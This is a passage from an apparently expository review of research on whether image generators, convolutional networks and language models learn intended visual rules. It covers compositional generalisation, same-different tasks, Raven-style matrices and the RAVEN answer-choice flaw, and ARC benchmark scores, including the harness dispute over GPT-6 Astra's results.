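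Later studies suggest that two values per attribute make the task easier than it usually is. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained models on more shapes and colours, with about 15,000 pictures each time. When each shape appeared in two colours on average, the models drew about 40% of the missing combinations correctly. With six or more colours, they drew all of them correctly. Adding more pictures of the same combinations did not consistently improve the results. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that models get worse at recombination as researchers leave more combinations out of the training data, especially for spatial relations, and that earlier successes came from data that covered the combinations densely.

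A model's design also affects how well it draws new combinations. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared generators that predict continuous numbers, as diffusion models do, with one that picks picture pieces from a fixed list. The continuous ones were much better at new combinations. Randomly leaving one attribute in ten out of the training labels typically caused diffusion models to fail on some of the new combinations, and ordinary captions leave out far more.

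Drawing something outside the range of the training pictures is harder than recombining what is in them. Bradley (2025) tested this in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* by asking models for more objects than any training picture contained. Only some models succeeded. In the successful models, each part of the picture depended only on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the request. Forcing a failing model to work this way made it succeed, which is good evidence that this local dependence causes the ability.

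Sethi and colleagues' arrow experiment is the closest of these to a clock hand. They trained models on arrows at every whole degree from 45° to 315°, gave the angle as a sine and cosine, and then asked for angles in the missing quarter of the circle. Of ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, four drew the missing angles with an average error below 2°, three were 8° to 15° off, and three failed badly near 0°. The same data and design therefore produced a rule that covered the whole circle in only some runs. When the arrow's position varied as well, the models never drew an angle from the missing quarter correctly.

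### Abilities that prompts don't reach

A model may also be able to draw something before it can do so on request. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary requests, some of the five runs produced them after about 8,000 training steps and others never did.

The researchers then tried two other ways of getting a small blue circle from the same models. In one, they added the component that stood for "blue" to the model's internal numbers. In the other, they asked for a stronger blue than any in training. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 training steps onward.

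Pushing the model hard towards blue failed before about 6,000 steps, so the push alone did not supply the missing ability. Something in the model had changed by then. The researchers also took the part that processes requests from a fully trained model and put it into earlier versions, which then drew the right circles from about the same point in training onward. The later training had mostly taught the model to connect requests to an ability it already had.

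Models learned an attribute faster when it changed the picture more. Park and colleagues call the size of this change the attribute's concept signal. The models learned colour sooner when the red and blue were less alike, and size sooner when the large and small circles differed more. If this holds for large generators, the time on a clock should be among the last things they learn, because moving two thin hands changes few pixels.

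Incomplete captions may explain why some image generators draw clocks at 10:10 whatever time the text requests. Park and colleagues give the similar example of a generator that draws a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one, presumably because captions rarely mention that strawberries are red. To imitate this, they removed the word "red" from some of the labels for red triangles. As they removed more, requests for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and finally red ones. Few captions for watch advertisements are likely to mention that the watch shows 10:10, so a generator could learn that position as part of what a watch is, though nobody has tested this explanation on clocks.

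Even with half of those labels missing, exaggerated requests produced blue triangles in all five runs after about 1,000 steps, but three runs still failed on ordinary requests after 2,000 steps. There was a similar gap with photographs of faces. One model never learned to draw women in hats on request, but drew them when the researchers changed its internal numbers.

### What a failed drawing proves

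A wrong clock shows only that one way of asking failed, and asking differently can help show what the model knows. MAI Image 2.5 failed with text but succeeded with a diagram, so it can draw hands away from 10:10, though it may not know where they belong at 2:35. Krea 2 failed with every request, which might mean that it lacks skill at drawing hands or that it can't use the diagram.

Bringing out an ability is different from teaching it. Cazzaniga's diagram and Park and colleagues' interventions did not change the weights, so any ability they revealed was already present. Güzelant and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion for 45,000 steps on more than 10,000 clocks. Their success shows that the model could learn to place the hands, but it doesn't show that the model could do so before this training.

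Researchers could also explain away any failure by claiming that a model has a hidden ability, just as they could by appealing to the slips in performance that Firestone describes. Park and colleagues avoid this problem because they name the interventions and show when those start to work, so their claim could have been proved wrong. A similar claim about clocks would need an intervention that makes a generator draw a time it can't draw on request, without the researcher supplying the positions of the hands. A diagram wouldn't qualify because it supplies those positions.

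The kind of error also matters. Flux.2 Max draws 10:10 for every written request, so its drawings are poor evidence of whether it knows the rule, as answers of 10:10 are in clock reading. Hands that move to the wrong place are more informative. In Cazzaniga's images from digits, 25% of the dials showed 10:10, 5% had the hands swapped, and 23% had some other wrong position. To draw a swapped clock, the model must have worked out something close to both positions, so it is better evidence of partial knowledge than a clock at 10:10.

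## Do networks learn relations and rules, or cues that predict the answer?

A network can often pick out a clock's hour hand by its typical thickness or length. When the task is to judge whether two things are the same, no single shape or colour predicts the answer, because a circle can appear beside another circle in a "same" picture or beside a square in a "different" one. This task should therefore be a better test of whether a network has learned a relation.

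### Rules about squiggles

*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) introduced 23 puzzles that later researchers used for a decade. Each puzzle sorts small black-and-white pictures of random closed curves into two groups by a rule. In the first puzzle, each picture has two curves, which are identical in one group and different in the other. Other rules concern whether one curve is inside another, or whether the largest of three lies between the other two.

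Twenty people saw one picture at a time, said which group it belonged to and were told whether they were right. The researchers counted a puzzle as solved after seven correct answers in a row, within a limit of 35 pictures. People solved 86% of the puzzles, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing, and on average saw about six pictures before finding the rule. The best learning program, which combined many simple measurements of each picture, did no better than guessing after ten examples of each group. With 10,000 examples, its error rate fell below 10% on 11 of the 23 puzzles.

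Some of those successes had little to do with the rule. In one puzzle, a small curve is inside a large one in the first group of pictures and outside it in the second. The researchers had matched the average number of black pixels in the two groups, but the pixels are more spread out when the curves are apart. A single cut-off on that spread sorted the pictures with a 9% error rate, without detecting whether one curve was inside the other.

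### Why larger pictures were harder

By 2018, convolutional networks could name the objects in photographs about as accurately as people. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine of these networks, with two to six convolutional layers, on each of the 23 puzzles. The networks did consistently worse on puzzles about sameness than on those about spatial arrangement. On the hardest puzzle, in which a curve is the mirror image of its partner, the best network was still close to chance after a million examples, whereas people had needed about six.

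Some of the puzzles have two shapes and others three, so they differ in more than their rules. The researchers therefore made a controlled version that used the same pictures for two questions. Each picture contained two small square patterns of black and white pixels. One network had to say whether the patterns were identical, and another whether they lay side by side or one above the other. The network that judged position learned quickly in every run and approached 100% accuracy. The network that judged sameness often failed, and when the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, over half of its ten runs never got above chance.

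Varying the size of the patterns and the size of the picture separately helped to show what the successful runs had learned. A pattern three pixels wide can take $2^9 = 512$ forms, and one seven pixels wide can take $2^{49}$, or about 563 trillion. If the networks had been storing patterns, the larger ones should have been far harder, but pattern size made no clear difference, while enlarging the picture around the patterns did.

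Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks learned filters that subtract one region of the picture from another. The result is zero when the two regions match, whatever they contain. But each filter works for only one distance and direction between the patterns. For patterns $m$ pixels wide in a picture $n$ pixels wide, the number of arrangements in which they don't overlap is

$$\frac{(2(n-m)+1)^2 - (2m-1)^2}{2}.$$

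Four-pixel patterns can be arranged in 1,380 ways in a 30-pixel picture, 6,360 in a 60-pixel picture and 62,280 in a 180-pixel picture. The network would need more filters for larger pictures, which fits the results.

The researchers conclude that the networks built features for particular arrangements "instead of learning the abstract 'rule' per se". That seems too harsh if they are right about the filters, because a subtraction filter correctly compares patterns it has never seen. The networks would then have learned a relation that they could apply to new patterns but not to new positions, which a yes-or-no answer about whether they had the concept would not capture.

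### New styles of drawing

Deeper networks soon solved the original same-different puzzles. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues used a 50-layer network whose accuracy rose above 90%, according to the magazine Nautilus. This weakened the suggestion that a network needs feedback from its later layers to its earlier ones to judge sameness. But the same drawing program made the training and test pictures, so the result didn't show whether the network could recognise sameness in other kinds of pictures.

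In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) wrote nine programs that drew pairs of shapes in other styles, then trained networks on the original curves and tested them on each new style. They measured the chance that a network gave a randomly chosen "same" picture a higher "same" score than a randomly chosen "different" one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. This measure is generous because a network can do well even if it puts the dividing line between "same" and "different" in the wrong place for a new style.

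The main 50-layer network scored above 0.9 on new pictures in the original style and 0.8 or more on the three styles that looked most like it. It scored between 0.7 and 0.8 when the lines were two pixels wide instead of one, and 0.7 or less with coloured lines or filled shapes, although none of these changes affects whether the shapes are the same.

The researchers then left out each new style in turn, training networks on the original pictures and the other new styles and testing them on the one left out. One could do the same with styles of clock to test whether a network has learned the rule or has only covered more cases. Training on more varied pictures improved transfer. A network designed to compare every pair of locations in a picture scored at least 0.8 on seven of the nine styles when they were left out. No network did well on the other two, one made of bent lines and one made of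 arrows.

Puebla and Bowers take the two exceptions as evidence that the extra variety hadn't taught the networks the relation. Another possible explanation is that the networks had learned to judge rough resemblance. They would then do well in most styles, where a "different" pair consists of two unrelated shapes, and badly in the bent-line and arrow styles, where it consists of the same parts put together the other way round. Rough resemblance is a looser relation than sameness, but it is still a relation between two shapes and can't be detected from the features of one shape alone.

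The paper concluded that learning same-different relations was "beyond the scope" of current deep convolutional networks. Puebla told Nautilus that such networks were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. Firestone, who applied the distinction between competence and performance to machines, also saw the results as evidence that the networks lacked the capability. Funke agreed that the tested networks hadn't generalised the concept, but warned against claiming that convolutional networks in general can't learn it.

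### Transfer after pretraining

Funke's caution was justified. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, the patch-based design that many vision encoders use. Some copies started untrained, while others had learned to label photographs or to match pictures with captions as part of CLIP, which trained on 400 million pictures. The researchers fine-tuned each copy on 6,400 pictures of paired objects and tested it on objects it had not seen.

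Without pretraining, both designs stayed at chance on squiggles like those in the original puzzles. With CLIP pretraining, the transformer got nearly everything right on new objects of the kind it was fine-tuned on. The table shows the percentage of pictures it got right with other kinds of objects.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs of objects |
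|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs of objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The transformer that learned from squiggles could judge sameness in the other three kinds of image, while the one that learned from coloured shapes did no better than chance on squiggles. CLIP-pretrained transformers also got 80% to 90% right on computer-rendered scenes of two objects on a table, turned to different angles, even though "same" always meant identical in every pixel during fine-tuning. The CLIP-pretrained convolutional network scored 82% to 87% on the other three kinds after learning from squiggles, so the earlier verdict was too strong even for that design.

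Training on the coloured shapes transferred badly because the pictures fit more than one rule. "Same" pairs matched in shape, colour and texture, and "different" pairs differed in all three, so a network could get every training picture right by comparing any one of the three. Tartaglini and colleagues tested this with pairs that matched only partly. A transformer without pretraining classified 86% of pairs as "same" when only their colour matched. The CLIP version did so for 89% of pairs that shared colour and texture but not shape, but for only 2% after fine-tuning on plain grey shapes. Squiggles have no colour or texture to compare, which is probably why networks learned the relation best from them.

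A network that compares colours has still learned a relation, though a narrower one than the researchers intended. The program that measured how spread out the pixels were failed in a different way, because it did not compare anything.

It is less clear how much the networks learned from the squiggles. A linear probe on the CLIP transformer, without fine-tuning, judged new objects of the same kind correctly 80% to 100% of the time, so the transformer already contained much of the necessary information. The photographs were not used in fine-tuning, but CLIP had probably seen similar pictures before. Infants under a year old need fewer than ten examples to generalise the relation, so the networks are still far behind by Chollet's standard of efficiency. Luck also mattered, since one of the five runs on squiggles transferred much less well than the others.

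### Comparing objects inside the network

High scores on new styles don't show how a network reached its answers. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied the internal workings of transformers fine-tuned on pictures of objects with 16 shapes and 16 colours. A "different" pair could differ in shape alone or colour alone, so the networks had to compare both. The CLIP version got at least 97% of new pictures right.

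The network did equally well on a harder task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does, so a pair of red circles and a pair of blue squares count as "same". The network has to judge each pair and then compare the two judgements, which children under six find difficult.

The researchers first measured which patches used information from which others. In the early layers, patches mostly used information from the same object. In the middle layers, they used more from the object's partner, and on the harder task they then used more from the other pair. One would expect a solution to proceed in this order, but that doesn't prove the network was comparing anything.

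Changing the network's internal numbers gave better evidence. Lepori and colleagues found one set of directions that carried an object's colour and another that carried its shape. They could insert the colour from one picture into another and change the answer from "different" to "same" without altering the shape. They then gave both objects in a pair the same made-up colour. The network usually recognised the match when that colour was made by adding the numbers for two real colours. It did less well with colours made by blending, and failed with random numbers. The comparison therefore didn't depend on a stored list of objects, but it worked only on numbers fairly similar to those the network normally produced.

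On the harder task, a probe could detect whether each pair matched from about the network's fifth layer onward. When the researchers added the direction for "different" to a matching pair at that layer, the network treated the pair as different. The same direction worked for pairs of any shape and colour, so it represented the relation itself. At later layers the probe could still detect the judgement, but adding the direction no longer had a reliable effect, so the network had stopped using that information.

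The CLIP and DINOv2 transformers showed this two-stage process most clearly. A transformer trained to label photographs also showed it, but some others didn't. Lepori and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch, with extra penalties that encouraged particular stages. The percentages below are for new pictures with familiar combinations of shape and colour.

| Extra penalty | One pair | Two pairs |
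|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 50.1 |
| Keep shape and colour separate | 94.6 | 54.4 |
| Look within objects first, then between them | 93.9 | 50.1 |
| Both | – | 94.1 |

The transformer that scored 50.1% on two pairs had the same design and used the same pictures as the one that scored 94.1%. It failed because of how it was trained, which the first row alone could not have shown. The other transformer's success also needs qualifying, because the penalties specified which properties to separate and in what order to work. It reached only 77.4% on combinations of shape and colour that it hadn't seen together.

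*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) has since provided a similar example. It reports that convolutional networks that fail to generalise the relation after ordinary training succeed after *meta-learning*, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it becomes good at learning a new one from a few examples. Changing the training was enough, though Puebla had doubted that convolutional networks would manage it without some other component.

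### A small matrix puzzle

The rule in a same-different task never changes. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that the psychologist John Raven introduced in 1936, the solver must also work out which rules apply. Here is a simple example.

| | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | small white triangle | medium white square | large white circle |
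| Row 2 | small grey square | medium grey circle | large grey triangle |
| Row 3 | small black circle | medium black triangle | ? |

Size increases along each row, so the missing shape is large. Shade stays the same within a row, so the shape is black. Each row contains a triangle, a square and a circle in some order, and the last row still needs a square, so the answer is a large black square. A test-taker normally picks from eight choices, so guessing succeeds 12.5% of the time.

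Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, wrote a program to generate such puzzles and trained networks on 1.2 million of them. Each rule combines a relation, an object type and an attribute, such as "progression, shape, size". Some relations are logical, such as XOR, where a shape appears in the third panel if it appears in exactly one of the first two. A puzzle has one to four rules, and attributes that no rule governs may vary at random as a distraction.

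The best network processed the panels in pairs and scored each choice separately. It got 62.6% right on puzzles from the same source as its training, while a standard 50-layer convolutional network got 42.0%. A network that was given only the eight choices got 22.4%. Guessing would get 12.5%, so the choices alone contained a little information about the answer.

### Holding back values and rules

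The researchers then controlled how the test puzzles differed from the training puzzles. For each kind of difference, they trained a separate copy of the network and tested it on familiar puzzles and on new ones of the kind left out of training.

| What was new in the test | Familiar puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Only the particular puzzles | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Sizes or shades between the familiar ones | 79.0% | 64.4% |
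| Pairs of familiar rules | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Pairs of familiar attributes | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Rules made of familiar parts | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Any rule about the type of a line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Any rule about the shade of a shape | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Sizes or shades beyond the familiar ones | 69.3% | 17.2% |

For the last row, the network trained on the lower half of the range of sizes and shades and was tested on puzzles that used the upper half. Its score fell from 69.3% to 17.2%. These are the fair figures to compare because puzzles in different splits can differ in difficulty. The network could handle values between those it had trained on, but it mostly failed on puzzles with rules such as "the shapes get bigger" when the shapes were larger than any in training. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it may not have perceived the unfamiliar values properly. If so, the score is weak evidence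 about whether it had learned the rule.

The network scored 12.5% on rules about the shade of shapes, the same as guessing. The researchers write that a person who could apply XOR to the colours of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colours of shapes. That is probably true of someone new to the test, but the network had seen more than a million puzzles in which the shade of a shape never followed a rule, and in many of them it probably varied as a distraction. Ignoring shade was the right thing to learn for those puzzles, and a person who had practised only on them might ignore it too.

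Training the network to name the rules as well as pick the answer improved its ability to recombine them. Accuracy rose from 41.9% to 56.3% on new pairs of rules and from 27.2% to 51.7% on new pairs of attributes. But on sizes and shades outside the range seen in training, accuracy fell from 17.2% to 15.5%.

Later networks did far better on the ordinary puzzles but did not close this gap. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, list one that solved 98.0% of the ordinary puzzles but only 14.9% of those with values beyond the training range. They complain that fewer than half of the published methods had been tested on any of the harder splits.

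### How RAVEN's choices gave the answer away

In 2019 another group published RAVEN, a set with 42,000 training puzzles, richer pictures and more rules in each puzzle. The program that generated the puzzles created each wrong choice by changing one attribute of the right answer. This kept every wrong choice plausible, but it also made the right answer the one that all the others resembled.

For the puzzle above, the eight choices might be the large black square; a large black circle, triangle and pentagon; a small and a medium black square; and a large white and a large grey square. Someone who has never seen the puzzle can count how often each shape, size and colour occurs among the choices.

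| Attribute | Count among the eight choices |
|---|---|
| Shape | square 5, circle 1, triangle 1, pentagon 1 |
| Size | large 6, medium 1, small 1 |
| Shade | black 6, grey 1, white 1 |

The most common values among the choices are square, large and black, and together they describe the right answer. Picking the most common values works without using rows, columns or rules, because the right value of an attribute appears in every choice except the few that alter it.

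A second group spotted the flaw and published a repaired set, I-RAVEN, in 2021. To build the choices, its program starts with the right answer and adds a copy with one attribute changed. It then copies both with a second attribute changed, and copies all four with a third changed, making eight. For this puzzle, the result could be every combination of large or small, black or grey, and square or circle. Each value occurs four times, so no value is the most common, and any of the eight choices could have been the starting point.

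Małkiński and Mańdziuk collected the scores of networks on both sets, including some that saw only the choices.

| Solver | Sees the puzzle | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | no | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| CoPINet | no | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| SCL | no | 94.2% | 12.2% |
| CoPINet | yes | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| SCL | yes | 91.6% | 95.0% |
| People | yes | 84.4% | – |

On RAVEN, two networks that saw only the answer choices scored higher than people who also saw the puzzle. They even scored slightly higher than the same networks did with the puzzle in view. On I-RAVEN, a revision meant to fix this flaw, networks that saw only the choices scored close to chance, which is good evidence that the fix worked. RAVEN-FAIR, another attempted fix, was less complete, and a network that saw only its choices scored 17.2%.

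### Equal scores, different abilities

CoPINet and SCL had almost the same score on RAVEN, so before the flaw was repaired there was no reason to think that one understood the puzzles better than the other. On the repaired set, I-RAVEN, CoPINet solved only 46.1% of the puzzles, while SCL solved nearly all of them. A score above 90% on RAVEN therefore didn't show whether a network could find the rules. CoPINet's score on I-RAVEN was still well above chance, so it must have been using some information from the puzzles.

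The check that exposed the problem takes little work. A researcher removes the part of the input that the rule depends on and measures how much of the score remains. If a model could still read clocks with the hands erased better than by always giving the single best answer, it would have to be using something else, such as the style of the watch or the light outside the window. The check can detect only cues that remain after the removal, so it wouldn't reveal that a model tells the hands apart by thickness, because erasing the hands removes that cue too.

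Passing the check also doesn't show how far a rule extends. SCL needed to see the puzzle to solve I-RAVEN, so it was using the relations between panels in some way. On the matrices of Barrett and colleagues, a version of SCL solved 96.3% of the puzzles within the training range of sizes and shades, but only 17.3% of those beyond it. Any rules it had learned were limited in a way that a person's wouldn't be.

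The failures on same-different tasks were just as easy to overinterpret. The networks tested did fail, but later studies changed the number of layers, the pretraining, the training pictures or the penalty, and any of these changes could turn a score near chance into a high one. A low score is evidence that a kind of network can't learn a relation only if the failure remains after researchers vary these things. Nobody has yet done this as thoroughly for extrapolation in matrices as for sameness, so the 17.3% is better evidence about SCL and its training than about neural networks in general.

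## Do models that solve ARC puzzles find the intended rule?

Networks that solve Raven-style matrices have usually been trained on tens of thousands of puzzles built from the same few rules. Chollet designed ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to make such training useless by giving every puzzle its own rule. A solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The best models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the first two versions of ARC, but a right answer doesn't show that a model found the rule the designer intended.

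### A small ARC puzzle

Language models usually receive ARC grids as text, with a digit for each colour and 0 for black. Here is a simple puzzle with two examples:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&3&0\\0&0&0\\0&5&0\end{bmatrix}\to\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&5&0\end{bmatrix}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}2&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&8\end{bmatrix}\to\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&8\end{bmatrix}$$

The solver then has to complete a third grid:

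$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&7\\0&0&0\\4&0&0\end{bmatrix}\to\;?$$

Someone looking at the colours would see a green square above a grey one, then a red square above a cyan one, and notice that the upper square disappears each time. By that rule, the orange square (7) in the third grid should disappear and the yellow one (4) should stay. A solver working from the digits might instead notice that the larger number stays each time. That rule also fits both examples, but it wrongly keeps the 7.

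Such coincidences are common because the colour codes are arbitrary. In each example, the surviving square is equally likely to have the larger or the smaller number. The chance that "keep the larger" or "keep the smaller" fits all $n$ examples is therefore

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n},$$

which is a half for two examples and a quarter for three. A number rule that fits the examples also gives the right answer on the test grid half the time.

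Chollet wanted to prevent two other shortcuts. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the newest version, each puzzle is unique so that memorised answers don't help, and has only a few examples so that a solver can't rely on statistics from a lot of data. The puzzles assume only basic ideas that people share, for example that objects hold together and that one thing can be inside another.

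### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) both use still grids. Puzzles in the second version often involve several steps or rules, and take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds in the first.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, of which *Schema* (2026) counts 25 as public. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out even the goal. Every game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. If a person typically needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model scores

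$$\min\left(1,\; (h/a)^2\right)$$

for that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit.

Scores rose quickly on all three versions. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the competition results, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives most of the recent scores. o3's 3.0% score comes from Chollet and colleagues' May 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2.

| Version | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
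| ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | 2020 | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Top competition score | 2024 | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 2025 | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at release | March 2026 | about 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
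| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's set-up | September 2026 | 99.9% |

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the score at release as 0.37%, before the foundation revised its figures. It also reported that the baseline $h$ came from the second-best of ten first-time players, whereas ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes $h$ as the median for players who finished the level. If the baseline changed, early and late scores aren't strictly comparable. But doubling $h$ could at most quadruple a score, so a change of that size would explain very little of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

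The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, which are the programs that pass the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other uses OpenAI's context management, which carries the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long.

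OpenAI described the problem with the official harness in July. The software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only the moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see about 42 frames at most. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

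ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its working into the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

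Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so the gap between its scores can't show that it lacked the ability to work out the games. The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on that harness should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, although OpenAI's table lists 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. Astra's 99.9% is better evidence of what it can learn, because the human players could also remember their reasoning between moves. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use but rules out software built for the benchmark.

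### Asking models for their rules

A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, while people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models solve such puzzles by using the intended rules. The study used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles that Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell published in 2023. ConceptARC has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 in total.

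The researchers asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the finished grid and the rule. They judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted the examples, or wrong. The table covers only right answers, with grids given to the models as text and to people as images.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
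| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and pick the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour.

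The comparison with people is less certain than it looks, because nearly a fifth of their right answers came with no usable rule. Among the rest, 9% relied on unintended or wrong rules. If all the answers without a usable rule did too, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. The 9% figure makes that unlikely, but people who wrote unclear rules may have understood the puzzle least. Nobody has tested whether people given digits instead of colours would use number rules too.

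A stated rule is also indirect evidence of how a model found its answer. In more than 90% of cases, the researchers found that the rule matched the grid the model produced. This check rules out many careless explanations, but two different rules that produce the same grid would both pass it. The researchers also ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids. Its rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55% of those grids, so the model may not have one settled rule for a puzzle.

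Changing the digits to symbols gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the model writes about its reasoning. Beger and colleagues replaced 0 with an exclamation mark, 1 with a question mark and so on, which leaves every puzzle's intended rule intact. GPT-5.2's average score fell from about 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from about 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Symbols may be harder for the model to read as a grid, which could explain some of the drop. A cleaner test would keep the digits but assign them to the colours at random several times. A solver that ignores the size of the numbers should give the same coloured answer each time.

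### The same puzzles as images

Showing the puzzles as images lowered the models' scores far more. The table compares how often each model produced the right grid with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. The rule figures for text are calculated from the researchers' results. All the models could run Python code.

| Model | Right grid, text | Intended rule, text | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images |
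|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With images, o3's score fell by 46 points on grids but only 17 on rules. It often worked out the rule but got the size of the grid or the position of an object wrong. All three models stated the intended rule for image puzzles more often than they produced the right grid, so their grid scores understate how often they found the rule.

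Beger and colleagues conclude that text scores overstate the models' ability. That is true of o3 and Gemini, but Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it gave the correct grid, even with text. Its overall score was therefore roughly accurate, although some of its correct answers came from other rules.

### More test grids for each rule

A wrong rule has a good chance of solving a puzzle with only one test grid. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, and each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. A number rule like the one in the small puzzle above would get all ten right only once in 1,024 tries.

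The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved all ten grids on 23% of the puzzles, none on 7%, and some but not all on the other 70%. If it had either found the rule or missed it completely on each puzzle, it would have solved all ten grids on about 63% of the puzzles and none on the rest.

Part of this inconsistency may come from slips in writing out the answer. A model that applies the right rule but miswrites one grid in ten would get all ten right only 35% of the time. The model could also have found a rule that works for only some grids. Reading its stated rules on puzzles where it got about half the grids right would help distinguish these two explanations.

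Qwen scored highest on puzzles about finding the centre, at 83%, but only 36% on those about sameness and difference. Sameness and difference were also very hard for convolutional networks, and they are still hard for this far larger model, at least when it has to use the comparison to transform a grid.

Mondorf and colleagues also compared Qwen's internal activations after it had read the examples in each puzzle. Activations for puzzles that called for the same action, such as recolouring or moving an object, were closer together than those for puzzles with different actions 73% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. For puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts, the figure was 64%. The model seems to represent what to do more clearly than the concept that decides where to do it. But the researchers didn't test whether changing the activations changed the answers, so the model may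 not use this grouping to solve puzzles.

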